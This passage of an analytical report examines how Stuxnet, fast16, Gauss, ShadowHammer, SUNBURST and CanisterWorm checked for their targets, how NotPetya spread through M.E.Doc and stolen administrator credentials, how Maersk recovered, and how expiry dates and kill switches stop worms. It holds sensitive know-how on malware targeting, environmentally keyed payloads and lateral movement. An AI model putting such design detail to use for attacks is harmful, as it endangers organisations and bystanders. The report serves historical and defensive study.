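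Langner thinks the worm's methods of spreading made it conspicuous, regardless of how many machines it infected. Version 0.5 looked much like a legitimate or pirated Siemens project, and an analyst in 2007 would have had to be looking for sabotage to notice anything wrong. The later versions carried several zero-days and stolen certificates, which would attract any antivirus researcher's attention.

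If Sanger's sources are right, the sabotage continued after the worm was discovered. Obama asked whether to shut the programme down. His advisers told him it was unclear how much Iran knew and showed him evidence that the worm was still doing damage, so he let the attacks continue. Newer versions hit Natanz over the following weeks. The latest variant that Symantec analysed dates from April 2010, so there is no public code to confirm that these newer versions existed.

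### What happened to the centrifuges

Version 0.5 of Stuxnet damaged centrifuges by closing valves so that gas pressure built up inside them. The later versions did it by changing the speed of the rotors, the spinning cylinders that separate the uranium. According to Langner, they raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes and then, about a month later, slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and brought them back up. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through one of them. Langner believes the aim was to wear the centrifuges out early and leave the engineers baffled, since destroying hundreds at once would have shown that something was wrong.

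Estimates of the damage centre on about 1,000 centrifuges. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* gives an estimate of up to 1,000 destroyed, while The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts the number ruined at around 2,000. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009, from 4,920 to 3,936.

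The centrifuges at Natanz ran in groups of 164, called cascades, so that fall of 984 equals exactly six cascades. Sanger's sources say that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down a whole cascade to look for sabotage. The number wrecked at any one time could therefore have been well below 984, though the total over the whole campaign could have been higher because technicians kept replacing failed machines.

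The dates do not match either. The officials in Sanger's account describe an attack that temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of about 5,000 centrifuges, but they place it in the summer of 2010, a year after the fall in Zetter's figures began. These may be two separate events, or somebody may have attached a familiar number to the wrong attack.

It is uncertain how much of the trouble was due to Stuxnet. Iran's centrifuges had an old, unreliable design, and Langner points out that the problems visible in 2009 could in theory have had an entirely different cause. Zetter thinks the changes match what the worm was built to do, but she cannot tell the effects of the new version from those of the old one. Iran's daily output of enriched uranium had risen by 20% by June 2009 and stayed at that level through the summer, even as the number of working centrifuges began to fall.

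The Obama administration estimated internally that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, and Langner estimates two years. Other experts told Sanger they doubted this, because enrichment had steadily recovered. Langner adds that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so even destroying every running centrifuge might not have caused a longer delay.

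### Whether the makers accepted the spread

Symantec suggested that the attackers accepted infections elsewhere. This must be true of the contractors, because the attackers infected them on purpose and returned to two of them in 2010. They may have wanted some of those infections for their own sake, since Stuxnet also collected information about the Step 7 projects it found, and these companies worked for much of Iranian industry.

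The makers could probably see some of the wider spread too. Infected computers that were online reported to the command servers, which the makers controlled long before Symantec began watching the traffic. Langner argues that by 2009 avoiding discovery was no longer the attackers' main concern. He speculates that some of them may have seen a benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do.

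Other evidence suggests that the attackers wanted to limit the spread. They made the worm delete itself from a USB stick after three infections, which they would not have bothered to do if they were indifferent. The officials Sanger cites describe alarm in the White House, where Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant and got hedged answers. Kaspersky also believes that the attackers lost control because of errors or design flaws. Officials had an obvious reason to call the spread an accident, and some had a reason to blame an ally for it, but their surprise is believable because a president's advisers may not have known what risks the programmers had decided to take.

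The most likely explanation is that the makers accepted infections at the contractors and some of their partners, but underestimated how far one of those infections could spread. They had some reason for optimism, because when they released the March variant, the 2009 version had circulated for nine months and nobody had caught it.

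## How malware checks whether it has reached its target

Stuxnet copied itself to almost any Windows computer it could reach, but it sabotaged only industrial controllers connected to equipment like that at Natanz. A *target check* is a test that malware runs to determine whether to spread to a machine or run its payload there. A check on spread limits how many computers a worm infects, while a check on the payload limits how many of those it harms. People who call a worm "targeted" often mean only its payload, so Stuxnet could be known for its precision even though it infected computers in 155 countries.

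Payload checks can be more exact because they can use more information. Before a worm copies itself to a computer, it can usually detect only what is visible from outside, such as the computer's address and shared folders. A copy already running on the computer can list the installed programs, examine the attached equipment and monitor it for weeks.

### Stuxnet's strict check and its loose one

Stuxnet replaced the part of Siemens's Step 7 software that carries data between an engineer's computer and a controller, which let it read each controller's configuration. Symantec found that the worm looked for one model, the S7-315-2, with a particular communications module. It then counted the frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, and continued only if there were at least 33 from two product lines. The Finnish company Vacon made one line, and Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran, apparently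 made the other.

If the controller passed, Stuxnet wrote its code to it. The code then recorded the speeds that the converters reported, and interfered only after about 13 days of readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, and Symantec noted that few applications use speeds as high as Stuxnet required. This routine would not have disrupted a waterworks that used the same controller and brand of converter.

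Stuxnet's general conditions for spreading mostly concerned whether it could run and stay hidden, and none of them involved uranium or Siemens products. It stopped running on 64-bit Windows and on computers with a certain marker, which Symantec thinks may have meant "do not infect". It copied itself to a USB stick only if the stick had at least three files and five megabytes of free space.

The strict check did not cover the whole payload either. The 2010 versions still contained an unfinished routine for another Siemens controller, the S7-417, which did not check for particular equipment. A missing function kept the sabotage from starting. Symantec's dossier says in one place that the code is never purposefully copied to a controller, and in another that Stuxnet writes it there. The dossier also describes a possible accident. If a controller already had a data block with the same number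 as one of Stuxnet's, the worm could change three bytes in it and disrupt whatever the controller was running. This may never have happened, but it could have affected any factory with that type of controller and a matching block number. Kaminska and colleagues' view that Stuxnet acted only on a very particular arrangement of equipment is therefore right about the finished routine but less certain about the unfinished one.

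### fast16, which restricted both

The makers of fast16 limited where it could spread as well as what it could alter. They compiled its carrier, the program that spreads and installs the rest of the malware, on 30 August 2005. The carrier listed the servers and shared folders it could find and looked up each machine's address. According to Symantec, it checked each address against the ranges organisations use for internal networks and against a rule about machines on the same subnet, or local section of a network. If the machine qualified, the carrier copied itself there with the logged-in user's permissions. Symantec concludes that the makers designed fast16 to stay inside the target's network.

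The address test was imperfect because organisations everywhere use the same internal address ranges. An infected laptop that joined another company's network would have found machines there that passed the test. But somebody would have had to take the laptop there, because SentinelLABS found only one method of spreading in the recovered sample, although the carrier had room for more.

fast16 also looked for traces of 18 security products, many of them personal firewalls, and refused to install itself or spread if it found any, unless an operator overrode the test. SentinelLABS thinks the list reflects what the operators expected to meet in the target's networks. The purpose was to avoid detection, but the test must also have spared some bystanders. It apparently ran only after a copy had reached the new machine and started, whereas the address test came before any copying.

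On an infected machine, fast16 changed programs as Windows read them into memory but left the files on the disk unchanged, so reinstalling the software would not have helped. According to the combined accounts of SentinelLABS and Symantec, its two most selective routines, one for the simulation program LS-DYNA and one for AUTODYN, ran a series of tests before tampering with anything.

| Test | What it excluded |
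|---|---|
| The program carries a mark left by Intel's compiler | Most software |
| It contains particular sequences of instructions | Nearly everything except certain builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN |
| The simulation uses one of three listed material models, mostly for high explosives | Ordinary work such as car crash tests |
| A value in the simulation reaches five times its starting level | The early part of a run, and small tests |
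| The density of the material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre | Practically all commercial work with explosives |

Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which carries an analysis made with Symantec, argues that the explosives test only narrowed the search and that the real target was a material far denser than explosives or the metals that companies usually study with these programs. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and fast16 did nothing until the simulation had compressed it to nearly 1.6 times that density. A third, cruder routine acted on values between 30 and 65 and immediately cut the output to a tenth.

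The LS-DYNA routine reduced the simulated pressure gradually. Symantec describes a straight-line reduction that would reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If ρ is the density, the fraction of the true value that remained was

m(ρ) = 1 − 0.99 · (ρ − 30)/30, for ρ between 30 and 60

The result was about 3% too low at a density of 31 and about 10% too low at 33. Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found an error of 1 to 5% unusual. By this formula, the error stays within 5% up to a density of about 31.5.

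Analysts differ on what the engineers would have concluded. According to Zero Day, they would have thought the pressure was too low and the design had failed, and wasted time and resources trying to fix a problem that did not exist. Albright doubts that the false figures would have ended up in a real device. When Symantec ran the altered software up to a density of 33, the simulated material compressed more than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw a false failure, a false success or simply odd results, and it thinks an expert might have noticed that some values were inconsistent with others.

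Researchers could have obtained a copy of fast16 for more than eight of the two decades in which it went unexplained. Somebody uploaded one to the scanning service VirusTotal in October 2017, and a researcher at SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, found it in 2019. According to Zero Day, he tried for years to decipher it without success, until he and a colleague used AI to work out its purpose. Even in 2026, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the carrier, and with little confidence.

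The payload puzzled even people who could read it. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) correctly described a routine that leaves values below one threshold unchanged, reduces higher ones along a straight line, and holds the result constant above a second threshold. Reversemode found the numbers 19, 48 and 60 in the configuration but could not determine their unit, and guessed that the target was simulations of material strength. Symantec later identified 48 and 60 as densities, which makes it likely that 19 was the normal density of uranium.

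### Gauss and the payload that needs a key

Anyone with a copy of the malware can read an ordinary target check, and a skilled person can remove it. The makers of Gauss, a piece of spyware, avoided this by encrypting a payload in the files Gauss put on USB sticks and leaving out the key. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) presumes that they did this because researchers had so quickly worked out what Stuxnet was looking for. Kaspersky (2012) counted about 2,500 computers with Gauss files on them, more than 1,600 of those in Lebanon, and found commands for intercepting data from several Lebanese banks.

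*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) had already proposed making keys from data in a program's surroundings, so that someone who analysed the program could not discover its exact purpose. In Gauss, the key comes from the target computer.

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the steps. The code lists the folders where Windows looks for programs, adds certain names from the folder where users install software, and tries every pair of entries. In general form, for a pair x:

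1. Test whether Hⁿ(x ‖ s₁) = V. If no pair passes, stop.
2. For the pair that passes, compute the key K = Hⁿ(x ‖ s₂).
3. Decrypt the payload: P = D_K(C).

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length and is practically impossible to run backwards. Hⁿ means applying it n times (about 10,000 in Gauss), and ‖ joins two pieces of text. C is the encrypted payload, D_K is decryption with the key K, and P is the readable payload. The malware contains C, the expected value V and two fixed strings, s₁ and s₂, but not x or K. Because the test and the key use different strings, knowing V does not reveal K.

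The payload therefore stays unreadable on the wrong computer. Somebody who captured Gauss could delete the test in step 1 but would still not have the key. This guarantee is much stronger than Stuxnet's, but it covers only the payload, and the rest of the malware can still spread and spy.

The weakness is that somebody might guess x. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success. It noticed that the code checks only installed software whose name begins with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table, which suggests a name in Arabic or Hebrew, or one beginning with a symbol such as a tilde. Cryptography Engineering expected guesses on fast graphics processors to succeed eventually, and thought the makers should have chosen a slower calculation.

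A reader replied beneath the post that the malware has to do the same calculation for every pair on each computer it tests. The reader measured about 5 milliseconds per pair. A computer with 30 entries has up to 900 pairs, so testing them all takes up to 4.5 seconds. If the calculation were a thousand times slower, the test could take more than an hour and might attract attention.

The main obstacle may have been finding the right names, rather than computing power. An analyst with a million candidates for each half of the pair would have a trillion pairs to test. That takes about 10¹⁶ hashes, which a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second would finish in under two weeks. But the search fails if either name is missing from the candidates, and a program written for one secret site may not be on any analyst's list. Nobody seems to have published a decryption of the Gauss payload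 since.

The scheme also has a drawback for its makers. If an administrator at the target renames a folder, the payload can never open there, and its makers may not find out why. The scheme keeps everyone else from learning what the payload does or warning the intended victim.

### Delivering to many and choosing a few

In 2018 attackers tampered with the program that updates computers made by ASUS, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Kaspersky, which named the operation ShadowHammer and announced it in March 2019, found that more than 57,000 of its own users had installed a doctored version, and estimated that perhaps a million users had installed one in total. The doctored program compared the hardware address of the computer's network adapter with a built-in list and fetched further malware only if it found a match. Kaspersky collected about 600 target addresses from more than 200 samples, so the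 attackers were targeting fewer than one in a thousand of the computers they may have reached.

They stored the addresses as hashes, much as Gauss stored V, but this did little to hide the addresses. A hardware address has 48 bits, and the first 24 usually identify the manufacturer. That leaves about 16.8 million possible addresses for each manufacturer's code, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. Other researchers soon recovered most of the list. Hashing hides a value only if the value is hard to guess, and the names that unlock Gauss were much harder to guess than these addresses.

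SUNBURST, the backdoor that attackers added to SolarWinds' network-management software, relied on its operators to choose the final targets. Up to 18,000 customers installed the doctored update in 2020. SUNBURST waited for up to two weeks, looked for certain security tools and checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network. It then sent the network's name to the operators, hidden in what looked like ordinary address lookups. According to the US government, the operators chose to go further at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

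A person who sees a victim's name can correct a mistake that a fixed list would repeat on every machine. But human review only works if the malware can report back and receive an answer, so it would have been little use behind the air gap at Natanz.

CanisterWorm, which a criminal group released in March 2026, used a much cruder test. It wiped data on machines that used Iran's time zone or had Farsi as their default language. These settings reflect the user's preferences and are a poor guide to where a computer is or who owns it. An Iranian student in Toronto may well use Farsi, while many servers in Iran probably run on universal time and in English. The test still excludes most of the world's computers, which NotPetya's payload did not do. But it selects victims by a rough proxy for nationality and does not distinguish government ministries from hospitals.

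### What target checks cannot prevent

All these checks depend on what the makers believed about the target. If the engineers at Natanz had switched to another brand of frequency converter, Stuxnet would still have infected the plant but would not have changed the centrifuges' speed. The makers of fast16 faced this problem repeatedly. The malware's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software, and the makers seem to have added rules for at least one older build after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to an earlier version when they saw strange results, and that the attackers then added rules for that version too. Zero Day reports that the attackers may have been receiving intelligence each time the engineers changed versions.

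A check can also match the wrong victim. If someone on ShadowHammer's list had sold their laptop, the new owner would have passed the check. fast16 checked only for a kind of work, so it would also have given false results to another country's weapons designers, even an ally's, if it had reached them.

Target checks can also make cleanup harder, because malware that will never run its payload on a machine can look the same as malware that has yet to run it. Stuxnet's code on a controller did nothing visible for 13 days, and SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks. Every customer that had installed the SolarWinds update had to find out whether it was among the hundred or so the attackers had chosen, and many could not tell without an investigation. With Gauss, owners could establish that the payload had not been decrypted on a particular machine, but not what it would have done if it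 had been.

Stuxnet also shows why makers who carefully restrict a worm's payload may put few limits on how it spreads. The worm could detect whether a computer had Step 7, and it contained a routine for uninstalling itself, so its makers could have had it remove itself from every computer without Step 7. But someone with no Siemens software might share a USB stick with the engineer the makers were trying to reach, and the worm could not distinguish that person's computer from thousands of others that offered no route to the target.

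## How NotPetya spread through an accounting program and stolen passwords

NotPetya's payload did not check for a particular target, so the number of victims depended on where the attackers released it and how far it could spread from there. They released it through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies use to file taxes.

About a million businesses, or 80% of those in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc, according to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary's *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp write that it was one of only two programs approved for companies working with the government.

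### The morning of 27 June

The attackers had been preparing for at least ten weeks. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) identifies three M.E.Doc updates (14 April, 15 May and 22 June) that contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to send commands to a computer. The backdoor fetched its commands from M.E.Doc's own update server, so its traffic looked like the program's regular check for a new version.

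According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), NotPetya arrived with the June update and lay dormant for five days. ESET's analysis and the server's logs suggest instead that the update contained only the backdoor, and that the attackers sent the wiper on 27 June. If so, a company that searched its computers on 25 June would have found no wiper, and the attackers could still have cancelled the attack.

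*The MeDoc Connection*, by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reconstructs the day from those logs. Shortly before 9:00 universal time, somebody logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password. By 9:12 the server was passing M.E.Doc users' requests to a machine the attackers controlled, which apparently sent the wiper to computers with the backdoor. This went on until 12:31. The attackers then restored the server's settings, and that evening they erased their own machine. Talos saw no infections at new organisations outside those three hours and twenty minutes.

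Once the wiper was inside a company, it spread without further instructions. Windows keeps the login details of logged-in users in memory so they don't have to retype a password for every shared folder. If NotPetya had administrator rights on a computer, it could read those details with a tool much like Mimikatz, which the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had written to demonstrate this weakness.

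The worm then looked for other computers. From a workstation, it tried the other computers on the same part of the network. Microsoft found that on servers, it retrieved the list of machines to which the company's systems had assigned addresses, which could cover many parts of the network.

The worm used a stolen password to copy itself to another machine and start the copy there with PsExec or WMIC, tools administrators use to run programs on remote computers. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018), which calls NotPetya "Petya", advises companies not to concentrate on blocking such tools. Administrators need at least one of them, and an attacker with a valid password can use whichever one remains.

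If this failed, the worm used the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya* (2017). Both relied on flaws in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed in March. They required no password but worked only on computers without the fix.

### Why patched computers fell

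Suppose an office has an old computer without the fix and a new one with it, and the technician who looks after both is logged in to the old one. NotPetya enters the old computer through EternalBlue and reads the technician's password. EternalBlue does not work on the new computer because the fix repaired the flaw in file sharing. But the fix did not change who could log in, so the worm can still enter with the technician's password, and its login looks like routine maintenance.

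Microsoft describes an organisation that had installed the fix on 97% of its computers and still suffered infections throughout its network. At that rate, a company with 1,000 computers has 30 without the fix, and any of them might hold a useful password. Installing the fix on every computer might not have been enough either, because the wiper reached the computer running M.E.Doc through a trusted program, without any exploit. If an administrator was logged in there, the wiper would have got its first password from that session.

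In the cases Microsoft investigated, NotPetya spread mostly through stolen logins, probably because many companies had rushed to install the fix after WannaCry in May. Patching reduces the number of vulnerable computers, N in the growth equation, but an administrator's password makes every computer that accepts it vulnerable again.

Microsoft reported two days after the attack that, by default, the worm spread for an hour before it restarted the computer, and did not resume afterwards. Microsoft thinks this time limit reduced the worm's reach. The limit hardly helped Maersk, the Danish shipping company, because the worm crossed its network in seven minutes.

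### Why borders did not hold

Although NotPetya spread only through internal networks, Microsoft saw infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries. Many multinationals had their Ukrainian offices on the same network as their headquarters, so staff in Odessa could use the same mail and booking systems as staff in Copenhagen.

Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp report that the worm also spread between companies, reaching some that did not have M.E.Doc through virtual private networks, which are encrypted links that join separate networks over the internet. This may be why Talos at first saw infections at organisations with no obvious tie to Ukraine, although it concluded that M.E.Doc was the only original source.

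Microsoft cut all of Ukraine off from its network during the NotPetya attack. Its security chief, Bret Arsenault, had received an alert that a supplier's device in the country was infected. He recalled having seconds to decide, on a day when Microsoft was closing its financial year and any interruption was risky, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. The cut depended on an early warning and on someone who was ready to act on it immediately.

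### Maersk's outage and recovery

Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, used M.E.Doc on one computer in Odessa. Idaho National Laboratory reports that an administrator logged in to that computer on 26 June, which gave the worm the credentials it needed. The administrator had presumably stayed logged in, since the worm probably did not arrive until the next morning and could read only the credentials of open sessions.

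Within about an hour, Maersk's systems had failed worldwide. Only eight of the 3,492 PCs in Copenhagen still worked, according to Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time (Infosecurity Magazine, *#Infosec2025*, 2025). Booking tools stopped working, as did cranes and gates at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. After several days, staff at the affected ports began keeping paper records and taking orders through WhatsApp and private email accounts.

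Banks ordered a shutdown of the whole network. He remembers it taking six to eight hours, while Steinberg and colleagues estimate about two. Even two hours was far too slow, because the worm had needed only minutes to spread.

Maersk's worst loss was the directory, the record of accounts and permissions that a Windows network checks whenever somebody logs in. Maersk kept copies on about 150 servers, and each could restore the others. This protects against a fire or a broken machine, but the worm knocked out almost all of the servers at once. Maersk had backups of most other systems, but the index to those backups was on an infected server, and the restored systems would have been of little use without a directory.

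One copy of the directory had survived because a power cut took it offline. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana, where the connection was too slow to send the data. An employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Banks says the copy was in Lagos and the company jet collected it there. Both accounts include Nigeria, so they may differ only on where the journey began. Banks thinks the drive saved the company up to four weeks.

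He decided to rebuild the Windows computers instead of cleaning them. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos that the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Idaho National Laboratory gives slightly different figures, 3,500 servers and 49,000 computers. Technicians planned to send out a clean version of Windows on USB sticks, but shops did not have enough. Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte instead sent the files over their own networks to local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Deloitte also studied the malware to keep it from infecting the new machines.

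The ten days covered only the main rebuilding. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three according to Banks.

Maersk's IT managers had already warned about outdated systems and too little separation within the network. They had a plan and a budget for a redesign, but the work did not count towards their bonuses and never went ahead. The Polish security site Sekurak quotes Gavin Ashton, who worked on Maersk's account systems, as saying that separating the network would have slowed the worm and patching would have helped. But he argues that the fundamental failure was in managing powerful accounts. The speed of the spread fits his view, since an account that works on machines in every country lets a worm spread across the whole network.

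### Why paying the ransom could not help

NotPetya demanded $300 in bitcoin and displayed an identification code that was supposed to let the attackers match each payment to the right decryption key. Microsoft found that the worm had generated this code at random. The code had no connection to the key that encrypted the disk, so the attackers could not have used it to unlock the computers of victims who paid.

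The worm encrypted data in two stages. Before the computer restarted, it encrypted many types of documents and left a note on the disk containing their key, in a form that only the attackers could read. After the restart, it encrypted the master file table, the disk's index of where each file is. In principle the attackers could have unlocked the documents, but the note they needed was on a disk that nobody could read normally.

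Not every infected computer reached the second stage. Some had Secure Boot, which stops a computer from starting with unrecognised code. Their owners could repair Windows, although they still needed backups to recover documents from the first stage. Banks says that Microsoft broke the encryption on Maersk's machines but had to treat each one separately. Microsoft's published advice, however, was that recovery was impossible once the malicious start-up code had run successfully, so Banks may have meant computers on which the process was incomplete. Either way, Maersk's loss was irreversible, because nobody could treat tens of thousands of machines one by one.

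Trend Micro's *Frequently Asked Questions* classes NotPetya as both ransomware and a wiper, which fairly describes its behaviour. But it made little money. Victims had paid only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to CCDCOE, or roughly 33 payments of $300. The ransomware disguise may have been meant to delay recognition of the attack. Talos had also seen attackers in Ukraine switch to ransomware earlier in 2017 after its software blocked their wiper, so they may have regarded ransomware as an acceptable substitute.

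Later on 27 June, Amit Serper of the security company Cybereason found a way to protect individual computers. When NotPetya started, it checked for a file with a particular name in the Windows folder and quit if the file was there, so an administrator could block it by creating an empty file with that name. The file could not repair an encrypted disk, and somebody had to put it on each machine before the worm arrived. The attackers could also have defeated it by changing the name in a new version.

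### Which separations would have stopped it

Talos advised companies with Ukrainian offices to put those offices on a separate network and allow only the access their business required. This would have protected the rest of a company but not the Ukrainian office itself, since blocking each step of the attack required a different separation.

| Step | Separation that would have stopped it | Remaining risk |
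|---|---|---|
| A M.E.Doc update brings in the wiper | A computer for tax returns only, with no link to the internal network | Loss of that computer |
| The worm reads an administrator's password | No logins to ordinary computers with powerful accounts | Passwords of ordinary users, and exploits |
| The worm uses the password elsewhere | Accounts that work only on a small group of machines | Other machines in the group |
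| EternalBlue infects unpatched neighbours | No file-sharing connections between workstations | Servers that must share files |
| The worm leaves the Ukrainian office | A barrier between countries, with separate administrator accounts on each side | The whole Ukrainian office |
| The worm destroys the directory | A recent copy that is kept offline | An outage until staff restore it |

Most of these measures make daily work harder. A technician who supports 40 offices would need many accounts, and an isolated tax computer cannot easily get figures from the company's accounting system. An offline copy of the directory is much less trouble, but Maersk had one only by luck. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, later called offline backups critical even in very large networks.

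### Whether the attackers meant it to leave Ukraine

The choice of M.E.Doc and the timing, on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, suggest that Ukraine was the main target. Most recorded infections were also there. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 affected machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, and CCDCOE put Ukraine's share of affected systems at 80%.

The proportion of the damage that fell on Ukraine cannot be determined from these percentages. Maersk alone rebuilt 45,000 PCs, more than twice as many as Microsoft counted worldwide. Adding them all to Microsoft's total as infections outside Ukraine would reduce the Ukrainian share to less than a quarter. That would not be a better estimate, because Microsoft must also have missed many Ukrainian machines and Maersk may have replaced some that were not infected.

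The attackers may also have had misleading evidence about how far such malware would spread. On 18 May they had used M.E.Doc to distribute other ransomware, XData, which could also move automatically within a network. ESET reports that XData spread mostly in Ukraine, and attributes the low number of infections to a clean M.E.Doc update released the day before, which left most users without the backdoor. If the attackers treated XData as a test, they may have attributed its limited spread to the malware's design rather than to the timing of the update, though nobody outside the group knows whether they reasoned this way.

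One reason to think the attackers didn't care about damage outside Ukraine, or intended it, is that foreign companies with operations in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, since they had to file taxes there. Powell even said that the attack hit every company that filed a Ukrainian tax return that year, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. Anyone who had studied the program for months would have known that multinationals used it.

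The attackers could also have chosen among these companies. ESET found that the backdoor collected the official number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine, and sent it with each request for commands. The attackers could have looked up these numbers and withheld the wiper from foreign firms, much as SUNBURST's operators selected their victims. Investigators cannot tell whether the attackers spared anyone, because the attackers erased the machine that received the requests. NotPetya hit many foreign firms, so any such selection was limited at best.

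Even if the attackers had withheld the wiper from foreign firms, the worm could still have reached those firms through links to Ukrainian partners. To control where it spread, the attackers would have needed to build a target check into the worm itself. Even a crude check of each computer's language setting, like CanisterWorm's, would have spared most of Maersk's computers outside Ukraine. NotPetya's makers knew how to add conditions, since the worm checked for certain antivirus products and changed its behaviour if it found them, but they did not add a check for the country.

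Steinberg and colleagues go further and argue that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Talos also counts companies that chose to work there among the targets. Microsoft considers it unclear whether the attackers intended such a wide impact. Talos notes that the attackers gave up a hidden way into most Ukrainian businesses for a single day of destruction. It infers, with moderate confidence, that they already had or could easily get similar access to the targets they cared about most.

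According to Steinberg and colleagues, NotPetya also infected Russian companies, including Rosneft and the gas producer Gazprom. A desire to punish foreign firms does not explain these infections. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) describes M.E.Doc as popular in Russia as well as Ukraine. If that is right, the attackers presumably expected some Russian victims and accepted them. Russia has denied that it was responsible.

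The attackers most likely wanted to damage the Ukrainian economy, regarded foreign companies' offices in Ukraine as part of it, and did not much care what happened beyond those offices. Given how much else they planned, it is hard to explain otherwise why they did not make the worm check which country a computer was in. They may still have underestimated how far it would spread, because its spread beyond Ukraine depended on how companies like Maersk had set up their networks and accounts, and the attackers could not have known those details for every company that used M.E.Doc.

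## Expiry dates, kill switches and clean-up operations

Once NotPetya was inside Maersk's network, nobody could stop it from outside. Several methods can stop a worm after its release, but they differ in who can use them and what they need to work.

| Means of stopping | Who can use it | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The makers, before release | A correct clock on the infected computer | Everything that happens before the date |
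| Marker on a computer | Anyone who controls that computer and knows the marker | Access to the computer before the worm arrives | Every computer where nobody has set it |
| Web address that the malware checks | Whoever controls the address | A connection to the address | Isolated networks, and versions without the check |
| Removal order | Whoever controls the command server | A connection, and malware that accepts the order | Offline computers and most USB sticks |

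### Stuxnet's clock and marker

Before installing itself, Stuxnet checked the computer's date and quit if it was later than 24 June 2012, the expiry date stored in its configuration. An expiry date needs no network connection, so it works even behind an air gap, where Stuxnet's makers might have had no other way to stop the worm. But it relies on the computer's clock, so a machine whose clock had reset to 2005 could still have been infected in 2013.

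VirusBlokAda reported the worm two years and a week before it was due to expire. To prevent that discovery, the March 2010 variant would have had to expire within 86 days of its first infection at the contractor Behpajooh. In that time somebody had to carry it to Natanz, where the sabotage would take about another six weeks. The makers could not know how long the journey would take, and if the worm expired on the way, they would have had to infect the contractors again. They apparently preferred a date that left plenty of time.

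An earlier expiry date might not have kept the operation secret, because a worm's files remain on infected computers after it expires, as the dormant copies of version 0.5 did.

Stuxnet also quit if a certain entry in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, held the number 19790509. Its makers may have used this check to protect their own computers. Symantec notes that the number could be a date, 9 May 1979, when Iran executed the Jewish businessman Habib Elghanian. It warns against drawing conclusions about who made the worm, since the makers would have had reason to implicate somebody else.

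Bystanders could not use the marker until analysts had found it, and by then antivirus programs could detect the worm. The marker, like the empty file that blocked NotPetya, protected one computer at a time, and only if somebody set it before the worm arrived.

### Flame's order to uninstall

Stuxnet's makers could have used its removal routine and command servers to try to remove it from infected computers, though no such attempt is publicly known. After the worm was discovered, defenders redirected its two command addresses. This kept the makers from controlling infected computers, but it also took away their main way of ordering a removal.

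The makers of Flame sent out an order to remove it. Flame was a large spying program found mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Researchers disclosed it in late May 2012. About a week later, Symantec reported that some of Flame's command servers had sent out a module that deleted the program's files and then overwrote the disk space with random characters so nobody could recover them.

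The overwriting suggests that the makers wanted to destroy evidence more than to relieve their victims. It came too late to destroy the evidence, because researchers already had copies of Flame. Symantec also captured the removal module on decoy computers it had set up to watch the malware.

The order reached only computers that contacted a server the makers still controlled. Computers kept their copies if they were switched off, had no outside connection, or contacted an address that defenders had already taken over. Flame could spread by USB stick, so some copies were probably on computers that never received the order.

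### How a web address stopped WannaCry

WannaCry locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and spread to other computers by itself. The American and British governments attribute it to North Korea. Like NotPetya, it used the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue, but according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, each copy tried to infect computers at random internet addresses as well as those on its own network.

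The outbreak began at about 8:00 universal time on Friday, 12 May 2017. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is a first-hand account of how it ended, written by the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins under his pen name. Hutchins was on holiday that week, and came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to reports that hospital systems all over Britain were failing at the same time. He got a copy of the malware from a colleague, ran it on a test computer, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address himself.

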